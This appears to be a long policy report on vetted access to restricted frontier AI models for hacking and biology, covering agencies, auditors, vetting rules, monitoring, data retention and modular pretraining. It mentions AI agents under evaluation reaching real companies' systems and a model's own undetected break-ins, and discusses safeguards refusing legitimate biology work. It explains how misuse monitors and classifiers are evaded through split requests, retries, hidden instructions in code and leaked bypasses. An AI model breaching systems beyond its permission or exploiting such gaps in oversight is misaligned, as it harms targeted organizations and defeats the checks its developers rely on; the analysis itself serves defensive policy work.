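### Agencies and authorized use

A company that catches an employee using Mythos to break into a stranger's network has good reason to stop him, but an intelligence agency may have ordered its employee to do it. The agency's rules may allow it to hack foreign networks, read private messages in bulk or track critics of the government, and the country's courts may agree. Whether people call this misuse depends on whose rules they apply, but the harm to those whose phones the agency breaks into is the same. Background checks on the agency's staff don't reduce that harm, though the terms of the contract might if somebody can enforce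 them.

The US Defense Department and Anthropic fought over such terms for most of 2026. In negotiations over a contract worth up to $200 million, Anthropic wanted to rule out using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department insisted that it must be free to use any technology it acquires for any lawful purpose, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

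On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label officials had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Military contractors had to cut their commercial ties with the company.

The military did not immediately stop using Claude. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a March Washington Post report that Claude was deeply embedded in military systems and that the Pentagon was still using it to support its bombing campaign in Iran. If an agency cannot easily drop a model on the president's orders, a developer that objects to the agency's use of it will probably struggle to withdraw it too.

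Two courts then reached different results under different rules. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation temporarily in March and permanently on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it. In Washington, an appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority thought the department had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to prevent it from doing work the department considered authorized. The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but other federal agencies can still use it.

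Neither ruling lets a developer impose limits on an agency that does not want them. Lin herself wrote that the department is free to choose its AI supplier. A developer's conditions therefore hold only while the agency prefers that developer's model to a rival's with fewer conditions.

Mythos improves on public models most in offensive hacking, which was not one of the two uses Anthropic objected to. An agency that wants to sift through private messages can use an ordinary model, because Fable's classifiers do not look for surveillance. So even if Anthropic had won everything it asked for in the negotiations, the agency would still have been free to do offensive hacking, which restricted access makes much easier. However, the dispute began before Anthropic announced Mythos, and later talks may have covered other terms.

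Some US officials have had access to Mythos itself. The South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026), a Reuters report, names the US government among the organizations that had access before the June launch. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, Lin noted in August that the government was still discussing with Anthropic the use of Mythos in sensitive applications. These discussions show interest in such uses, but they are not evidence that an intelligence agency has used Mythos to attack anyone.

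Lin also found that Anthropic has no back door into models running in national security systems. That should reassure an agency worried about interference from its supplier, but it also suggests that the developer could not see misuse on such a system or cut off the user, as it can with a bank. Oversight then falls to inspectors, judges and legislators with security clearances, and its quality varies greatly between countries.

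### Do states already have these abilities?

There is a good argument that approving a large intelligence agency adds almost no misuse risk. Such agencies employed skilled hackers long before Mythos, and they buy tools from contractors like Trenchant. If they want to break into a particular company, they can probably do it without the model. On this view, the risk should be measured against what an agency's own staff can already do, and the model only saves them some work.

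A model that only saved an agency's experts work would still let the agency attack more people. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to attack The Last Ones, its simulated company network. At that rate, an agency with 50 such experts could attack about 100 similar networks a week. With a model that succeeds in six attempts out of ten, the number would depend much more on how much computing power the agency buys. The real increase would be smaller than this calculation implies, because real networks have defenders and somebody still has to choose the targets and use what the agency steals. But an agency that once kept its experts for its most important targets could start attacking ordinary companies, journalists or opposition parties.

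Surveillance has become cheap in a similar way. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Mythos 5.2, and a million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words. Reading ten million 30-word messages would cost about $3,200, plus a charge for the model's output. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. This seriously changes what a government can afford, but very little of the change comes from vetted access, because cheaper public models can read messages too and an agency can run an open-weight model without accepting anyone's terms.

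Repression without AI also takes many people, some of whom may refuse an order or talk to a reporter. An agency that can do the same work with a model and a few operators has fewer people who might do either. The effect is hard to quantify, but it applies to both hacking and surveillance.

The argument that access adds little risk because agencies already have the ability is also much weaker for small states. A police force with no exploit writers would gain the ability to produce exploits, and to do so at scale. Allied governments will be tempted to ask for the same access as the United States, and some have weaker courts. Approving one more such agency could add more risk than approving the National Security Agency, the main US signals intelligence agency, which already had the most ability.

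### Auditors and the three levels of access

An auditor who tests a model with its safeguards on learns how well the safeguards work but may learn little about what the model can do. If the model refuses to write an exploit, the auditor can't tell whether it could have written one. That matters because somebody may later find a jailbreak or steal the weights. Auditors therefore often need a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, and a way to switch off the classifiers.

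*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside evaluators' access into three levels and matches each to a standard in the European Union's Code of Practice. The Code requires developers to give these evaluators "appropriate" access but does not explain in detail what that means.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What else the evaluator receives |
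|---|---|---|
| AL1, black box | Send requests, read the answers and the model's reasoning, use a helpful-only version, turn classifiers off | Basic facts about training and safeguards, the standing instructions the model runs under |
| AL2, grey box | Also train the model further on the evaluator's own data and see how likely it was to choose each word | The classifiers' responses, details of the developer's own tests |
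| AL3, white box | Also read and change the model's internal states while it works, and train it towards any chosen goal | Full internal test reports, a breakdown of the training data, direct use of the classifiers |

AL1 suits small updates and low-risk models, AL2 suits large jumps in ability, and AL3 may be justified when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation result. As far as Charnock and colleagues knew when the paper appeared in January, outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model.

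Evaluators already get the helpful-only model, the version most useful to a criminal, at AL1. A malicious evaluator could ask it for help with a cyberattack, as the paper acknowledges, and would not need to see inside it. Further training at AL2 might make the model somewhat better at a harmful task. Otherwise, the higher levels mostly increase what can leak. An evaluator who studies the classifiers learns how to get past them, and if the evaluator's notes became public, anyone could try the same methods on the released model. At AL3, an evaluator may be able to reconstruct parts of the model, possibly even its weights, from its internal signals.

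A leaked bypass could therefore do more damage than an auditor's own misuse, because it could lower the safeguards for every customer at once. The developer can retrain its classifiers, but only once it learns of the leak.

Charnock and colleagues think such leaks are unlikely and that developers can manage the risk. For instance, the evaluator can work at the developer's offices or through an API that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. They judge that AL2 is clearly within reach and unlikely to pose significant security risks. That may be right, but they wrote before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A helpful-only version of a model that writes working exploits is more dangerous to share than most of the models they had in mind.

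The small number of auditors greatly limits the total risk they pose. Suppose 20 people at auditing organizations and 2,000 people at companies can use a restricted model, and each is equally likely to misuse it. Auditors would then account for about 1% of incidents, and their average incident would have to be 100 times as harmful as the companies' for the total harm to be equal. Misuse through an API probably wouldn't be that much more harmful, because a penetration tester with Red Team Access can already do much the same. Theft of the weights could be, so it is much clearer at AL1 than at AL3 that auditors pose less total risk than companies.

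Auditors also tend to have the model for a short time. The Code of Practice treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations, but auditors have often had less. Two evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, got a week at most to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Short access leaves less time for misuse, but it also means that auditors mostly find the obvious problems, since they don't have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

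Auditors still pose some risk. Outsiders are known to have reached Mythos Preview through only one organization, and it was a contractor that evaluated models, so even a small group can have a weak member. An auditor that works for several developers may also unintentionally pass knowledge from one to another. That would help the rival's products more than it would help criminals, unless the knowledge concerned safeguards.

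AI agents under evaluation also reached real companies' systems in 2026, both in OpenAI's tests and in tests a partner had built for Anthropic. These were accidents, not misuse, so they belong in an estimate of how safely people run evaluations.

Refusing access to auditors can also increase the risk of misuse. If a developer tests a model alone and misses a dangerous ability, it may release that ability to everyone. Millions of accounts would then have access to it, compared with the few dozen added by an audit.

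### Life scientists

Biologists were among the first to complain about Fable 5's safeguards. AI researchers also objected to the rerouting of biology and chemistry questions as soon as the model came out, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a polemic by an anonymous biologist, complained that safeguards like these would block questions about undergraduate coursework and users' own health. Anthropic later conceded part of the point. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

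This probably helped students and patients more than working scientists. The same month, Anthropic wrote that Fable would keep blocking professional biology and drug development, and that biology and chemistry researchers would have to use its weaker Opus models. It also offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted Claude subscriptions, with the same restrictions. The restricted model was available only through a separate programme, developed with the US government, which had just enrolled its first participants.

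By September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promised that scientists would soon be able to enrol, and in November they could apply for Mythos 5.2 through the Life Sciences Verification Program. The programme went from a few participants to open applications in about three months. The number of people with access may still be small, since applying does not guarantee approval.

OpenAI also favours institutions over individuals. It offers a less restricted service to select institutions that already have a contract with it, and considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access, according to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. In a separate description of its biology access, OpenAI asks for a research purpose that fits the institution's mission, so a cancer institute that wanted help with influenza would presumably have to explain why. A scientist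 who works alone has no institution to vouch for her and may find it very hard to get access.

In biology, the risk from a restricted model is greatest with a person or group that has a working laboratory but lacks a particular skill. Anthropic's concern about "well-resourced" groups fits this description, and a university laboratory may contain such people too, for example a chemist who has never worked with viruses. A novice who steals a virologist's login would gain the most from the model's expert advice, but has no laboratory, materials or practice in handling a pathogen. The virologist has all of these but already knows much of what the model could tell her.

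The baseline also includes the developer's own staff. Anthropic has built a laboratory for physical biology experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, which carries reporting by Reuters. Some of its employees may therefore already have access to both a Mythos-class model and a laboratory. Approving a few well-run outside laboratories would increase the number of people who have both.

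There is little evidence about real attempts at misuse. Business Standard notes that Anthropic said in September it had found examples where its systems could have been used to help develop biological weapons, and that some people were sceptical of the claim. The case for caution therefore depends on how much harm a single successful attempt could do, not on any record of scientists abusing their access.

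### The cost of refusing researchers

Individuals with a record of reporting flaws can qualify for Anthropic's Defense Access, as can universities, but Help Net Security reports that individuals cannot currently get Red Team Access. An independent researcher who wants to show that a flaw is dangerous therefore has to use Defense Access, where Opus 5.5 hit a block in 46 of 50 runs. She can still write the exploit by hand or use an open-weight model, just as a criminal with the same access would.

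Without special access, academics who study AI safety can test only the released version of a model, where safeguards conceal what the model can do. Limits on the number of requests may also leave them with too few results to draw reliable conclusions. They may be unable to repeat an experiment after the developer replaces the model, and Charnock and colleagues say this makes the developer's claims harder to check.

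Researchers who want to look inside a model therefore mostly study open-weight ones. By reading or altering these models' internal states, they have found dangerous abilities that ordinary questioning missed. But the best open-weight models trail the closed ones by months, at least in hacking, and nobody knows whether a method that works on them will work as well on Mythos. If a developer refuses access, only its own employees can find out.

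A university is probably harder to secure than a bank because it has visitors, shared computers and students who leave every year. That is a reason to let academics do their most sensitive work through the developer's API and for a limited time, but only a weak reason to refuse them access altogether. A few hundred academics would add little to the thousands of company employees who already have access, and some of the academics would be looking for faults in the safeguards that everyone else depends on.

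## How far do vetting, monitoring and limits on use reduce the risk?

Developers can lower the risk by vetting the banks, testing firms and academics they admit and limiting what they can do afterwards. The published rules of the two largest cyber programmes should stop many impostors and make stolen logins much less useful. The rules do little to stop an approved employee whose misuse looks like ordinary work, and neither developer has published figures on how often that happens.

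### Who gets into Anthropic's programme

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has unusually detailed public rules. At the beginning of December 2026, Anthropic set these conditions for its three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, checking whether flaws are real | Authorized attacks and exploit writing | High-risk tests of critical systems |
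| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Background checks on staff | Not required | Required | Required |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Every tier includes the newest Mythos model. An individual bug hunter with a Pro subscription can therefore use Mythos 5.2 by paying for the extra usage, though Anthropic still blocks most offensive work at that level.

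The evidence an applicant needs depends on the tier. Individuals show a government photo ID, describe their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs one credential in its own name, such as a professional accreditation or a recent credit in the public register of software flaws. A firm without one must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers, and show a recent contract, report or client reference. A company's in-house team must show that the company runs a serious security programme and that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

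These checks make it harder for a shell company to pose as a security firm. A gang that wants exploits quickly will probably not wait a year and hire two certified testers. But a credit for reporting a flaw is weaker evidence that a firm is genuine than it used to be, because public models now find flaws in most of the open-source code Anthropic has tested them on. A fake firm could probably earn a credit with an ordinary subscription. An intelligence service has the resources to meet any of these requirements.

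Anthropic relies on the applicant's word for many of the security controls. An organization attests that its staff use two-factor authentication. For Red Team Access, it also attests that it runs background checks, uses only devices it controls, and restricts where its network can send data. Anthropic's published review steps don't include inspecting any of these controls. A bank will probably tell the truth, because it has lawyers and a reputation to protect, but it may be wrong about what happens in a distant office. A firm founded to deceive Anthropic will claim to have the controls whether or not it does.

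Background checks also find only people with a record, so they would probably have missed the artists who leaked Sora and the Trenchant manager who sold hacking tools.

### Fewer users and shorter-lived keys

Anthropic enforces some of its rules through its own software, so they don't depend on the customer's honesty. In its developer console, Red Team and Specialized Access work only if the customer has turned off API keys. If an organization exceeds its user limit, which includes administrators, all its workspaces lose this access until it is back within the limit.

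The limits could greatly reduce the number of people who might turn dishonest or lose a password. Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, had guessed that thousands of people could use Mythos Preview at about 40 companies. With a limit of 25 users each, 40 companies would have at most 1,000. However, the limit seems to apply to each account an organization has with Anthropic, so a large company with several approved accounts could have more. Anthropic approves the team an organization names, but the organization chooses which team members get access and can add more of them without applying again.

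Defense Access has no such limit by default. On Anthropic's Team plan, it applies to every user, including those who do no security work.

An API key is a long string of characters that a program sends instead of a password. Programmers often leave keys in code or configuration files, where a thief can find them. An approved organization must replace its keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working, but a thief who needs only one exploit still has enough time to get it. From 15 December, Defense Access will ban long-lived keys, and Anthropic recommends short-lived credentials that it issues to a particular program. Defense Access will also require a form of login that a fake website cannot capture, as the two higher tiers already do.

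These changes protect well against thieves who buy passwords and keys on underground markets. They work less well if malware on an employee's laptop uses the model while the employee is logged in, so for Specialized Access Anthropic also asks for managed devices with malware protection. Login rules would probably not have stopped the Discord group, because one member already had permission to use Anthropic's models through his work for a contractor.

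### The government's review and the two-day tier

The US government takes part in reviewing applications for Specialized Access. This may reduce the risk from applicants' owners and business partners, because officials can know things about a company that Anthropic cannot find out. The White House's concern about SK Telecom is an example, whether or not it was justified. But officials are unlikely to object to hacking by their own agencies or close allies, so the review does little to prevent misuse authorized by the US or a close ally.

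Many existing users also skipped the strictest review. Help Net Security reported that members of Project Glasswing moved into Specialized Access without a new approval for the models they already used. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, however, says Anthropic vets each member of the tier with the government. Both may be true, since Anthropic had worked with the government on some of the earlier admissions, but outsiders cannot tell how closely the first members were examined.

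For Defense Access, a two-day review leaves little time to look into an applicant's past, and a rejected applicant can try again after seven days. This tier therefore relies mainly on what Anthropic blocks after approval. In Anthropic's test, Opus 5.5 with Defense Access completed only 4 of 50 simulated attacks.

That test may understate what a criminal could get from the lowest tier. Searching a large codebase with a cheap open-weight model produces many false alarms, and separating them from real flaws takes skill. Defense Access covers this sorting because defenders need it too. A criminal with a real passport and a plausible story could use Mythos to pick out the flaws worth attacking, then write the exploits by hand or with another model.

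### A defensive and an offensive request can look alike

OpenAI's description of its access programme for GPT-5.5 includes an example in which a user asks for an exploit for a flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The ordinary model refuses and offers safer help, such as a program that checks whether a site runs an affected version. For an approved user, the model builds a vulnerable demonstration server and the code to attack it. Because the response depends on who is asking, this safeguard works only if OpenAI approved the right person and that person is still the one using the account.

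Real security work can look even more like crime. In late July, three researchers at the company Hacktron used Claude to break into the accounts of some OpenAI customers, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. Claude Opus 4.8 found flaws in the software behind OpenAI's community forum but could not exploit them. Anthropic released Opus 5 that night, and by the next day the researchers had gained access. They could read private ChatGPT conversations and could have reached connected email accounts.

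OpenAI pays outsiders to report such holes, and Hacktron hoped its report would earn it access to one of OpenAI's less restricted cyber models. A thief might have made many of the same requests. The useful evidence for telling them apart was what the researchers did with the access once they had it, which was outside the model's traffic.

Bug hunters' permission to test a product is particularly hard to check. Anthropic counts independent bug-bounty research as internal use, which every tier covers, so an approved user may have a good reason to examine another company's product without being that company's employee or contractor. A monitor that flags every unfamiliar target would constantly flag these users.

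In every access tier, Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request that states a malicious purpose. It still blocks real-time deployment of ransomware in the Red Team tier, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI kept similar limits when it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders in May, blocking tasks such as stealing credentials, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026).

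Most of these bans concern what an attacker does after breaking into a system. Restricted models have their clearest advantage in writing the exploit used to break in, and Red Team users need that ability for their work. Stated malicious intent is also banned, but a criminal who doesn't state it can write the exploit with Mythos, stay within the limits, and then encrypt the victim's files with ordinary ransomware.

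In a simulated intrusion, Opus 5.5 did about as well with Red Team Access as with no safeguards, so the blocks that remain under that access apparently make no difference to an ordinary break-in. They may still prevent some disasters, because the simulation did not test whether the model would help shut down a power grid.

### How OpenAI divides access

OpenAI also has a lower and a higher tier, but it relies more on keeping particular models away from particular users. OpenAI gave these settings at the end of November:

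| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Public safeguards, unless the organization also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Public safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

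Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Blue but not for Red, although OpenAI has made a few exceptions. Approval therefore makes no difference to what an individual can do with OpenAI's newest general models. Anthropic gives approved individuals the newest Mythos and uses classifiers to block offensive use. This gives honest bug hunters a better tool, but OpenAI's approach is safer if someone defeats the classifiers, because a Blue user who jailbreaks GPT-6.2 Astra gets only what any member of the public could get the same way.

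Daybreak is off by default even after approval. An administrator must enable it for chosen people or projects, and the user must then turn it on for each request. Someone who steals a login from another part of the company therefore still faces the safeguards that apply to the public. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts API requests only from an approved list of network addresses. A stolen key won't work from the thief's own computer, but it could still work from a computer he has taken over inside the company. Anthropic's checklist for applicants includes no such address list.

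OpenAI asks applicants about their organization, its security skills and the work they plan, but it publishes much less than Anthropic about what evidence applicants need. The lack of detail makes the rules harder to game, but also harder for outsiders to judge. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* noted that the company has long been reluctant to pick a small number of defenders centrally. OpenAI wants to admit as many legitimate defenders as it can verify.

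### Letting customers have the results but not the model

An approved firm can give others access to the model by selling services that use it. Anthropic requires separate permission for each such service and sorts the services by how much the customer can control.

In a managed service, the firm's staff use Claude and check the results before giving them to the customer, who never prompts the model or sees its raw output. In a constrained product, the customer runs a defensive tool but cannot direct the model behind it. Anthropic accepts these products only at the Defense Access level and with data retention on. It does not yet accept products in which customers can prompt the model.

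This closes much of the supplier-and-customer route, as long as firms declare what they sell. A firm that secretly resells access would not apply for permission, and its customers' requests would look like those of its own staff. Anthropic can expel such a firm only if it detects the resale.

OpenAI bars ordinary Daybreak users from using the model to serve customers and runs a separate partner programme for firms that want to. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), the partner keeps access to the model, and the safeguards "can include" identity checks, limits on what can be tested, logging and human oversight. Partners such as Accenture and IBM probably have most of these safeguards anyway, but "can include" does not commit a smaller partner to any of them.

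A tool that performs only one function restricts users more firmly than a rule does. Claude Security, for example, returns only flaws and suggested fixes, and Anthropic says that permission to run its scans does not let a customer use Mythos anywhere else. Someone who steals the customer's login therefore cannot simply ask for an exploit.

Two gaps remain. First, Anthropic intends the tool for code the customer owns, but selecting a repository mainly shows that the customer can read it. The customer may have copied the code from an open-source project or stolen it from a company. Second, a user might hide instructions in the code that push the model to reveal more than the tool should, though Anthropic and its partners say they check that the model stays within its task.

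The safest arrangement sends the results only to people who can fix the software. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which gives open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models (Anthropic, 2026). A project's maintainers are usually the first people who should be told about a flaw, so the results go to few people who shouldn't have them. A finding can still leak before users install the patch.

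### Monitoring and the problem of false alarms

Once an outside organization has access, the developer has to detect misuse in its traffic. A single request often reveals little. An attacker can split a job into harmless-looking pieces, or send hundreds of slightly different versions of one request until the model complies. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites these repeated attempts as a reason for keeping data, along with espionage and extortion campaigns that are visible only across many requests.

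Since June, Anthropic has therefore kept prompts and outputs from Mythos-class models for 30 days before deleting them, or longer if it has flagged them or must keep them by law. Its staff cannot normally read them, but a small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled process, for instance after an automated system has flagged it. Each time they do, a log that they cannot alter records the access.

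Monitoring across many requests works best against stolen logins and copying, which tend to produce unusual volumes or patterns. It is worse at catching a careful insider. Suppose 10,000 people have approved access and 10 of them misuse it. A monitor that flags 90% of the misusers and 1% of the honest users would produce 9 correct flags and about 100 false ones. The false-flag rate may well be higher, because legitimate penetration testing can look like misuse. At 10%, there would be about 1,000 false flags for the same 9 misusers. Reviewers would have to ask many honest users to explain themselves, and a misuser with a good explanation could easily get through.

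Misuse can also stay hidden for much longer than thirty days. Anthropic took seven months to notice one of its own models' break-ins, and could do so only because it still had the transcripts. If a company discovers in March that somebody used an unknown flaw against it in January, the customer records that might reveal the source could be gone.

### Confidentiality against detection

Customers have good reasons to object to having their sessions retained. A bank's sessions may contain private client data, and a security firm's sessions contain details of weaknesses in the systems it tests. Retention also creates a misuse risk. If Anthropic stored a month of sessions from hundreds of organizations, anyone who stole the records could find unpatched flaws in those organizations' systems.

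Anthropic relaxed its data retention requirement in September after business customers complained, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). Eligible organizations can use Fable without retention for their own internal work until a new system is ready. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes this exemption as temporary and says that the usage policy, the real-time classifiers and the company's enforcement systems still apply.

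The retention exemption matters more in the cyber programme. An organization that already has the exemption for Fable or Mythos can also use the Cyber Verification Program without retention for internal work. The classifiers still block most hacking requests from public users without retention, but they blocked none of the 50 test runs for a Red Team user. An exempt testing team can therefore write exploits with few real-time blocks and leave no transcript for Anthropic to search. This is the weakest combination in the rules, and Anthropic has not said how many organizations have it.

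Amazon's Bedrock cloud service does not yet support human review of automated flags, which the programme normally requires. Anthropic therefore admits only organizations with a retention exemption to the programme through Bedrock, so it does not keep any of their sessions there.

The planned replacement is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that it entered public beta on 24 November but was not yet generally available. The customer can keep the records in its own cloud account and encrypt them with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems check a rolling window of traffic for signs of cyber or biological misuse and stolen logins. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the flags go directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them.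 Customers can choose any of the three options, customer-controlled storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review, without the others.

For a stolen login, this is probably a good trade. The company wants to catch the thief and can ask the employee whether he made the requests. It also knows what work it gave him, so it may judge a flag better than Anthropic could. However, Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer now has to staff the alert queue, and a small firm may not have anyone to spare.

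Sending warnings only to the customer works poorly when the customer is the one misusing the model. A shell company that copies the model, or an agency that uses it to break into journalists' phones, could ignore warnings about its own conduct. Storing each customer's records separately may also make it harder to recognize a single attack that uses accounts at several companies, unless Anthropic's systems can compare traffic across them. A sensible compromise would be to send routine flags to the customer and the most serious ones to the developer as well, perhaps without the customer's code or client data.

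OpenAI handles approval for Daybreak separately from zero retention. Projects that use GPT-6 Cyber with zero retention must set up Private Safety Processing, which Willing describes as a way to monitor for misuse without keeping customers' prompts and outputs. OpenAI therefore requires this substitute for retention before it gives access to its most dangerous model, while Anthropic has let some users go without retention before its own substitute was finished.

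### No public record of abuse by approved users

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many applicants it rejects, how many approved users it has removed, or how often an approved user has misused a restricted model. Anthropic wrote in the summer that it expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake and to block some approved work, but gave no numbers. SK Telecom's removal is weak evidence about misuse, since it followed a White House request.

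The closest thing to a record of misuse is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one case of illicit copying, none of the misuse cases involved Fable or Mythos-class models. This is mildly reassuring, because Glasswing's partners had been using Mythos for several months by the end of that period. But the report includes only the most notable cases that Anthropic detected. It evidently leaves out the Discord group's use of Mythos Preview, so unauthorized use of a restricted model can be missing from this record.

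Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, all before it announced Glasswing. The published description does not separate approved users from others. Anthropic concluded that dangerous users now stand out by how they organize their work and no longer by their technical skill. If so, monitoring how a user combines many requests is more useful than checking the user's skill through certificates and accreditations.

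A low number of removals could mean good vetting or poor detection. To help tell which, developers could send in fake applicants and have trusted testers act out misuse from approved accounts, then report how many they caught.

### Taking the knowledge out of the model

Classifiers and refusals leave dangerous abilities in the public model, so a jailbreak can bring them out. A developer could instead train a separate model for each kind of customer, leaving out data that customer should not benefit from. But five kinds of customer would need five training runs, which is far too expensive for the largest models.

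*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) to get nearly the same result from one run. Most of the researchers work at the company AE Studio, and two are at Anthropic.

GRAM adds a small module of artificial neurons to each layer of a language model for every sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, the virology modules always learn from it, while the rest of the model learns from it only some of the time. On general text, the rest of the model always learns, and GRAM also occasionally switches on a random module so that the model learns to work with or without it. After training, the developer can switch off the virology modules for one customer, which should remove most of what the model learned about virology, and leave them on for another.

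In the main experiment, the researchers trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and code, plus about 40 million tokens from each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The model did about as well on a subject as one trained specially for it when that subject's module was on, and about as badly as one that had never seen the data when the module was off. The four modules can be combined in 16 ways, and switching on several at once did not make the model worse.

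The researchers also tried to restore the missing knowledge by training each model on 512 passages from the removed subject. This largely reversed the effects of a conventional "unlearning" method, which tries to erase knowledge after training. GRAM resisted the retraining about as well as leaving out the data did. An attacker with much more data could probably recover part of the ability with either of these two approaches.

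GRAM also coped better with badly sorted training data. The researchers compared each model with an ordinary one, measuring how far through its training the ordinary model predicted text on a subject equally well. When only half the data had labels, GRAM with its modules off matched an ordinary model 60% of the way through training on the removed subjects. A model trained without the labelled data matched an ordinary model 85% of the way through, because it still learned from the unlabelled half. This matters in practice because no developer can label everything on the internet correctly.

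Even 60% is far from zero, partly because training on general text already helps a model predict specialist text. The gap between removed and retained subjects widened as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, which is encouraging. But the researchers trained only one model of each type at the two largest sizes, and frontier models are much bigger. They measured how well the models predict text, but did not test whether the models can hack or study the later training that turns such a model into an assistant.

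Cybersecurity may be the hardest subject to separate from useful skills. The cybersecurity data in the experiment consisted of research papers, but writing exploits also depends on a deep understanding of ordinary code. Removing everything useful for exploits would probably ruin the model's ability to program. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous skill overlaps heavily with a useful one. Virology looks more promising because most customers don't need it.

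GRAM would mainly protect the public model. A jailbreak cannot switch on a module that the developer has turned off on its own servers, and a thief cannot steal the module from a recipient whose copy of the weights lacks it. An approved virologist or penetration tester would still get the module, and so would anyone who stole their login.

An approved login would then be more useful to a thief. In the earlier example, a restricted model could write 40 exploits and a jailbroken public model 30, so a criminal who could jailbreak the public model gained 10 exploits by stealing access. If removing the module cut the jailbroken model's total to 15, the same theft would gain him 25. Total misuse would probably fall, because far more people can try to jailbreak a public model than can steal an approved login. But each approved account would add more risk, and the developer would have to guard it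 more carefully.

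## Does giving defenders access reduce misuse overall?

Giving defenders access can also prevent misuse. If a bank uses a restricted model to find and fix a flaw in its payment system, criminals can no longer exploit that flaw, whether or not they have access to the model. Access reduces misuse overall if the attacks it prevents outweigh the ones it makes possible. In cybersecurity, this depends mostly on how quickly defenders fix the flaws they find, and by autumn 2026 the published figures showed fixes for only a small share of them.

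### Differential access

Security researchers call the strategy behind the cyber programmes differential access. It means deciding who can use an AI system with strong hacking skills in such a way that defenders gain more from it than attackers. Its proponents worked it out in 2025, before Anthropic announced Mythos, and they distinguish three grades:

| Grade | When it fits | Who gets the model | A close example from 2026 |
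|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower-risk abilities, such as those open-weight models already have | Anyone, with extra help for important defenders | Searching source code for flaws with Fable 5.1 |
| Manage Access | Medium-risk abilities | Checked users, usually in tiers | The Cyber Verification Program and Daybreak |
| Deny by Default | Abilities that would let a small gang attack like a state | A few selected defenders | Project Glasswing in April |

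Proponents suggest stricter grades of access for more capable models. They would measure capability on AISI's scale, which runs from 0 (no hacking skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state), using the model's highest score in any area. Even under the strictest grade, they want some defenders to have the model.

Proponents argue mainly that refusing defenders access does not reliably stop attackers. A hostile state can build its own model, steal one, or use an open-weight model that is slightly behind the best. If no defender has had a comparable model, the first attacker to get one will face software that nobody has tested with a model that capable. They call this an "offensive overhang".

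The criteria for choosing defenders would be how well an organization can use and protect the model, and how many others depend on it. The maker of an operating system does well on both, and each flaw it fixes protects all its users, though it is also a prime target for spies. A whole town depends on its water utility, but the utility may have nobody who could use the model, so it would probably gain more from a finished security product.

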